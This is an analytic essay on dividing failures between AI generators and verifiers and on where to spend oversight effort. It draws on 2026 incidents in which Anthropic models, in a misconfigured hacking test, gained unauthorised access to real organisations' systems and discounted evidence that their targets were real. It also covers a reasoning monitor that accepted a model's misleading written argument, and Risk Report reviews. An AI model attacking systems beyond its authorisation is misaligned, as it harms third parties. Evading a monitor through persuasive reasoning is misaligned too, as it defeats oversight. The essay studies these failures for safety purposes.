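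Checking every action of an agent that takes dozens of small actions an hour would defeat the purpose of using it. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) propose that the person in charge instead set rules and conditions for escalation in advance, inspect the results and revise the rules. That person must answer for what the agent does, even when not at fault, because they had the opportunity to take precautions. The paper distinguishes failures of specification, translation, compliance and inspection, and assigns responsibility differently for each. Investigators could use the written rules to determine whether the agent broke an instruction or was never given one.

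### A misconfigured test and the models' conduct

Several incidents in 2026 involved both a faulty environment and harmful model behaviour. Anthropic was testing its models' hacking skills in exercises built by an outside partner. The instructions said that the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. Models then gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. In July, Anthropic reported three such incidents after reviewing 141,006 test runs. It found a fourth in August, in transcripts that the first review had missed.

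Anthropic's explanation changed as it investigated. In July, it described the incidents as closer to operational failures, since the models appeared to believe that their targets were simulated. In September, it concluded that it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their beliefs. It now faulted the models for interpreting evidence in ways that favoured continuing the task and for pursuing the task recklessly. TechSpot quotes the company as describing both a "failure of operational security" and models that are not "perfectly aligned".

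Anthropic believes the incidents wouldn't have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended, which would make the misconfiguration a but-for cause. That doesn't excuse the models' conduct. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate incident in which the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given one of the same models internet access, and the model again took unauthorised actions.

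Anthropic examined the conduct using a form of replay, restarting one model, Claude Mythos 5, from points in its transcript after editing the evidence it saw. Stronger signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but didn't significantly change its actions. Only an unambiguous statement that the target was real stopped it from continuing by the same route. In another test, fresh copies of the model looked at the evidence one piece at a time and judged that 79% of it came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such evidence in only about 1% of its steps.

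Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the exercise permitted the attack. None of the instructions specified which systems the models could target. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. In Baum and colleagues' terms, the missing limits look like a failure of specification, so clearer instructions might have prevented this incident even with the internet connection open. They would be less certain to work for Mythos 5, which followed a reminder of its limits 90% of the time when the reminder came immediately before its next action, but only 40% when it came three turns earlier.

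These replays are limited because another model simulated the responses from outside systems, language models graded most of the results, and the restarted runs began with the earlier misbehaviour already in their transcripts. The replays are better evidence that the model's context influenced its conduct than they are evidence of exactly what the model believed.

Anthropic also says which checks failed. The models were running without the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks, as is standard in these tests, so no such verifier was in place. Anthropic's pre-release testing gave no warning because no earlier exercise had combined a task that had no permitted solution with mixed signs of whether the setting was real or simulated. The public account of EchoLeak is less specific and doesn't describe how the failed filters were designed.

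The company then ran several monitors on the three incidents it had studied in depth, much as researchers compare verifiers on a frozen candidate pool. The safeguards on a later public model would have blocked all three, and those in one of its coding products would have blocked two. A new monitor that reviews models' written reasoning after the fact caught two. It missed the one involving Mythos 5 because it accepted the model's written argument that no real systems were at risk, and so repeated the generator's mistake.

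Anthropic has an interest in how others interpret these incidents, since it made the models, commissioned the tests and wrote the assessment. It has published the Mythos 5 transcript and signed an agreement for METR, an independent evaluation group, to investigate all four incidents. The agreement gives METR access to transcripts from outside the incident period and lets Anthropic's employees share confidential information with METR's investigators.

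## Using attribution to decide where to spend oversight effort

The part that accounts for most of a system's past failures isn't always the best one to improve. In the running example, the generator is right on 30% of attempts, the verifier accepts 90% of correct candidates and 20% of wrong ones, and each task gets five candidates. Splitting the failures into coverage loss and selection loss attributes 57% of them to the verifier. The table gives the success formula's predictions for four possible changes, with gains calculated before rounding.

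| Change | Success | Gain in points | Wrong answers delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.1% | | 31.7% |
| Raise the generator's solve rate to 40% | 72.1% | 11.0 | 24.0% |
| Halve the false acceptance rate to 10% | 69.5% | 8.3 | 18.0% |
| Double the candidates to ten | 65.5% | 4.4 | 34.0% |
| Halve the false rejection rate to 5% | 62.8% | 1.7 | 30.9% |

The modestly better generator raises the success rate the most, even though coverage loss accounts for fewer failures than selection loss. It cuts coverage loss from 16.8 points to 7.8 and selection loss from 22.0 to 20.1.

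The ranking changes if wrong answers do harm. Halving false acceptances prevents more wrong answers than the better generator does, while doubling the candidates produces more wrong answers. If a correct answer earns 1 point and no answer earns 0, halving false acceptances becomes the better choice once each wrong answer loses more than about 0.44 points.

The better generator's advantage is also easily lost, because stronger generators tend to make errors that are harder to catch. If its errors raised the false acceptance rate from 20% to 24%, switching to it would do no better than keeping the old generator and halving false acceptances.

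Cost can reverse the order again. Emadi writes a system's lifetime cost as the sum of its development cost, its update cost and the running cost of every query. Suppose better tests cost $10,000 to write and nothing to run, while a better generator costs an extra 2 cents per task. With the generator, each additional solved task costs 18 cents at any volume. With the tests, it costs $1.20 if the system handles 100,000 tasks and 12 cents if it handles a million. The tests become cheaper at about 660,000 tasks, although neither part's share of the failures has changed.

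### Filtering harmful actions

When a verifier filters an agent's actions one at a time, a harmful action gets through only if the generator proposes it and the verifier misses it:

harm rate = generator error rate × miss rate

If 5% of the generator's proposed actions are harmful and the verifier misses 20% of those, 1% of all proposed actions are harmful and get through. Halving either the generator's rate of harmful proposals or the verifier's miss rate lowers this to 0.5%.

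Dividing blame between the generator and the verifier doesn't help decide which one to spend oversight effort on. Perfecting either one would prevent all the harm, so the Shapley value always assigns half the blame to each, whether the verifier misses 1% of harmful actions or 90%.

The product formula (harm rate = error rate × miss rate) is easy to misuse because changing the generator can change the verifier's miss rate. Suppose the error rate is 5% and the miss rate is 20%, so the harm rate is 1%. A new generator that makes half as many errors would lower the harm rate to 0.5% if the miss rate stayed the same. But if the verifier misses 32% of the new generator's errors, the harm rate falls only to 0.8%, two-fifths of the expected reduction. At a miss rate of 40%, the harm rate would stay at 1%.

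Some of this rise may be avoidable when the verifier gives scores. Iyengar used 19 reward models as verifiers to compare wrong answers on MATH-500 from a model with 8 billion parameters and one with 70 billion. With a fixed acceptance threshold, 16 of the 19 accepted more of the larger model's wrong answers. When Iyengar reset the thresholds so that 90% of each generator's correct answers passed, only 9 of the 19 still did, about what chance would produce. The larger model's answers had generally scored higher, so a stricter threshold could offset the difference. This adjustment isn't possible with a test suite that only passes or fails programs, because it has no threshold.

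The formula also leaves out harmless actions that the verifier blocks. In the example, 9,500 of the 10,000 actions are harmless. If a stricter threshold halved the miss rate but raised the share of harmless actions blocked from 1% to 3%, it would stop 50 more harmful actions and block 190 more harmless ones. Halving the generator's error rate instead would prevent the same amount of harm without blocking those 190 harmless actions, if the miss rate stayed at 20%.

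### Importance measures from reliability engineering

Engineers who assess the risks of complex installations such as nuclear power plants have a similar problem. They rank components with importance measures, each of which corresponds to a different counterfactual substitution:

- **Birnbaum importance**, named after the mathematician Z. W. Birnbaum, is the risk if the part always failed minus the risk if it never failed.
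- **Risk reduction worth** is the current risk divided by the risk if the part never failed.
- **Risk achievement worth** is the risk if the part always failed divided by the current risk.

For the filter with a 5% error rate and a 20% miss rate, they give the following values.

| Measure | Substitution | Generator | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birnbaum importance | Replace a part that always fails with a perfect one | 0.20 | 0.05 |
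| Risk reduction worth | Replace the current part with a perfect one | Infinite | Infinite |
| Risk achievement worth | Replace the current part with one that always fails | 20 | 5 |

In this system, a component's Birnbaum importance also measures how much a small improvement to it would reduce harm. Lowering the generator's error rate by one percentage point reduces the harm rate by 0.20 points, while lowering the verifier's miss rate by one point reduces it by 0.05. The generator is not necessarily the better target, though, because a one-point reduction would remove a fifth of its errors but only a twentieth of the verifier's misses, so it may be much harder to achieve.

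Risk reduction worth corresponds to the experiments with an oracle verifier. It is infinite for both parts of the filter, since perfecting either one would remove all the harm. In the running example, where the system selects among five candidates, the verifier's risk reduction worth is 2.3 and the generator's is about 39,000. Like the Shapley values, these figures depend on comparing each part with a perfect one.

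Risk achievement worth measures how much the system already depends on a part. Without the verifier, the filter's harm rate would be five times as high. If the verifier missed only 1% of harmful actions, its risk achievement worth would be 100, but improving it could lower the harm rate by at most 0.05 points. A team would have little reason to improve that verifier further, but a strong reason to make sure nobody switches it off.

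Risk achievement worth depends on how the analyst defines "always fails". In the running example, a verifier that accepts everything would raise the failure rate from 38.9% to 70%, for a worth of 1.8. One that accepts only wrong candidates would raise it to 100%, for a worth of 2.6. All three measures reflect a change to one part with the other held fixed, so they would not capture the rise from 20% to 32% in the filter example. The team has to recalculate them with new measurements each time the generator changes.

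### Evidence for a spending decision

Published studies often report that a system improves when it gets more samples, a larger model or more checking. In a September 2026 review, Emadi asks when such a result justifies spending money differently, and describes four kinds of claim. A mechanism claim is about which component accounts for a change. A tested allocation claim is about which tested use of a budget is better. A conditional performance claim is only that a particular procedure improves when it gets more of a resource. A frontier claim is about the best performance possible within a budget, including from systems that nobody tested, so it requires a proof or some other guarantee.

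A breakdown of failures into coverage loss and selection loss is a claim about how the failures happen. It can suggest which changes to try, but not which is the best use of a budget.

Many results don't support the decisions about allocating effort that readers might base on them. Emadi discusses a 2026 study in which Roberts and colleagues jointly chose a model's size, its amount of training and the number of samples. They optimized for coverage, so they didn't account for the effort of picking out the correct sample. In other studies, researchers used the answer key to sort questions by difficulty before deciding how much computation each should get, which a deployed system can't do.

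Emadi also warns that a verifier's average error on independently drawn answers may not predict how it performs when a system searches for high-scoring ones. A team therefore needs to measure the generator, the search and the verifier together.

### Planning from a labelled pilot

Iyengar developed a planner, SPLIT, that makes this kind of comparison from a small set of graded examples:

1. Draw several candidates per task from each available generator, and record which are correct and which the verifier accepts.
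2. Estimate how solve rates vary between tasks, how often different generators fail on the same tasks, and how the verifier's errors vary and repeat.
3. Use an extended version of the success formula to predict the success rate of every affordable combination of generators, candidates and verifier calls.
4. Choose the combination with the highest prediction.

Iyengar tested the planner on published outputs from seven benchmarks in mathematics, science and software. The planner chose a combination using half of the tasks, usually with 32 candidates per task, and Iyengar then tested that combination on the other half. On average, the chosen combination fell 0.02 to 0.8 percentage points short of the one that turned out to be best. Every fixed rule lost at least 2.5 points in at least one setting. The table shows the smallest and largest average losses in the main comparisons.

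| Fixed rule | Smallest loss | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|
| Use the strongest model | 0.9 (CodeContests) | 12.7 (MATH) |
| Use the model with the highest accuracy per unit of cost | 3.4 (CodeContests) | 20.7 (MATH) |
| Divide the budget among all models | 2.3 (CodeContests) | 16.7 (MATH) |
| Ask for one verdict per candidate | 0.1 (MATH-500) | 2.6 (GPQA) |
| Ask for nine verdicts per candidate | 1.7 (MATH-500) | 3.8 (GPQA) |

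The largest losses overstate how badly the fixed rules would do if applied sensibly. On MATH, the strongest-model rule did badly because small budgets couldn't cover even one answer from the 70-billion-parameter model, so it submitted nothing. The planner instead generated three answers with the 8-billion-parameter model and solved 36% of problems. On CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, the planner had no statistically significant advantage over the strongest-model rule when real tests served as the verifier. If every model had cost the same per token, the strongest-model rule would have been the best choice there.

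The 0.8-point figure is also for the best version of the planner in each setting. On SWE-bench Verified, a version that used the same acceptance rate for correct repairs on every task lost 2.4 points, hardly better than the 2.6 lost with a fixed acceptance threshold. A version that let the verifier's accuracy vary between tasks lost 0.3. Automatic selection between the two versions lost 0.6, which is a fairer estimate of what a team could expect. The planner's plans for this benchmark used no verifier for a single attempt, a lenient threshold for two attempts and a stricter one for four or more.

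The planner can choose well even when its predictions are inaccurate, because it only has to rank the options. If every prediction is 8 points too high, the ranking is still correct. On CodeContests, the largest error in predicted success averaged from 3.2 to 8.5 points, depending on the budget, but the loss from choosing the wrong combination averaged only from 0.2 to 1.2 points.

Measuring how failures overlap also avoids wasting resources on a second generator that adds little. On MATH, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B mostly failed on the same problems. If their failures had been independent, combining them would have added 5 points. The planner predicted a gain of 2.4 points, and the actual gain was 1.6.

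This is a tested allocation by Emadi's criteria, because it measures the answers the system returns and makes its choices without using the answer key for new tasks. But the budgets cover only generation and verification, not the pilot. The CodeContests pilot required 6,720 graded programs for three generators and 70 tasks. That much grading is reasonable for a system that will handle a million tasks, but perhaps not for one that will handle a thousand.

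The pilot must also resemble deployment. Iyengar used small pilots of the oldest submissions to SWE-bench Verified to predict the coverage of later submissions, and every method badly underestimated it. The experiments also allocated only computing. A team allocating people's time would have to measure reviewers at their intended workload, because a reviewer who gets twice as many cases may become less accurate.

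A team can also move effort between tasks as results come in. In simulations based on the CodeContests measurements, Iyengar stopped work on a task once the verifier accepted a candidate and moved the unused budget to unsolved tasks. This raised success by 0.56 points on average (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.80) with the same total budget.

### When extra judges lower precision

Adding judges seems like a safe way to spend an oversight budget, but it can make the accepted answers less accurate. Suppose the system accepts a candidate when a majority of k verdicts favour it. Let T_k be the probability that the majority accepts a correct candidate and F_k the probability that it accepts a wrong one. Since the ceiling on success depends on the verifier only through the ratio of false to true acceptances, Iyengar shows that k verdicts give a lower ceiling than one verdict exactly when

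F_k / F₁ > T_k / T₁

Extra verdicts lower the ceiling if they increase false acceptances by a larger factor than true acceptances. This can happen because a majority vote amplifies whatever most verdicts favour. In one of Iyengar's examples, 60% of wrong answers each have a 75% chance of being accepted by a judge, and the rest each have a 5% chance. A single verdict accepts 47% of wrong answers, but a very large panel accepts 60%, because it nearly always accepts the more convincing ones. If 40% of candidates are correct and the single judge and the panel both accept 90% of those, the ceiling falls from 56% to 50%.

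With real judges, the damage was much smaller. On MATH-500, at least six of eight language-model judges accepted a third of the wrong answers. Going from one verdict to nine increased false acceptances by about 5% and true acceptances by about 3%, which meets the condition for a lower ceiling. But those figures combine easy and hard problems. When Iyengar calculated the ceiling for each problem, it fell on 61% of them, but the average only went from 71.8% to 71.7%. Success changed by −0.3 to +0.1 points. The extra verdicts mainly wasted money that could have paid for more candidates.

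On GPQA, nine verdicts reduced false acceptances by a quarter and increased true acceptances by 7%. The average ceiling rose from 56.9% to 63.8%. A team that collected several verdicts on each of a few hundred graded answers would learn which case applies before paying for a larger panel.

### Attributing safety

The same reasoning applies when a system has not yet caused serious harm and the question is which part explains that. In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic concluded that, as of July 2026, the risk of its models causing catastrophic harm through misalignment (pursuing aims their developers did not intend) was low. Its reasons include that the models probably lack strong abilities to cause harm covertly, that severe misalignment is unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent much of the remaining harm. The report claims only that safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent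 a catastrophe if severe misalignment affects a model's behaviour generally and has escaped detection.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

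This was an expert judgement, as nobody had removed the safeguards or substituted a more capable model to measure how the risk changed. The review was also "relatively lightweight" and relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but Jurkovic and colleagues state that the company made no redactions and that their conclusions did not change during Anthropic's review.

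A hypothetical calculation shows why it matters where a system's safety comes from. Suppose there is a 2% chance that a model attempts something catastrophic, a 5% chance that it could succeed if nothing stopped it, and a 50% chance that the safeguards miss the attempt. The risk is the product of the three, or 0.05%. Removing the safeguards would only double the risk, while removing the limits on capability would multiply it by 20.

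If a later model has a 50% chance of being capable, the risk rises tenfold to 0.5%, even though its alignment and the safeguards are no worse. Restoring the original risk would require lowering the safeguards' miss rate from 50% to 5%, or making attempts ten times less likely. If the more capable model also evades the safeguards better, so that they miss 80% of its attempts, the risk rises to 0.8%.

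Capabilities are already growing. METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above an earlier model, Fable 5.1, on tasks whose results can be checked. On the separate danger of automated AI research, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from models as of July 15 was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR's 2025 review of the case for Claude Opus 4 had likewise relied partly on that model's limited capabilities.

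A developer in this position can't use its record of past incidents to decide how much to spend on safeguards. In the invented calculation, miss rates of 50% and 5% would both almost certainly produce a record with no catastrophes. To tell them apart, the developer has to test the safeguards against deliberate attempts to evade them, made by people or models at least as capable as the next system. Anthropic lists sudden changes in capability with scale among the limitations of its assessment, so waiting for the next model before starting those tests would be risky.
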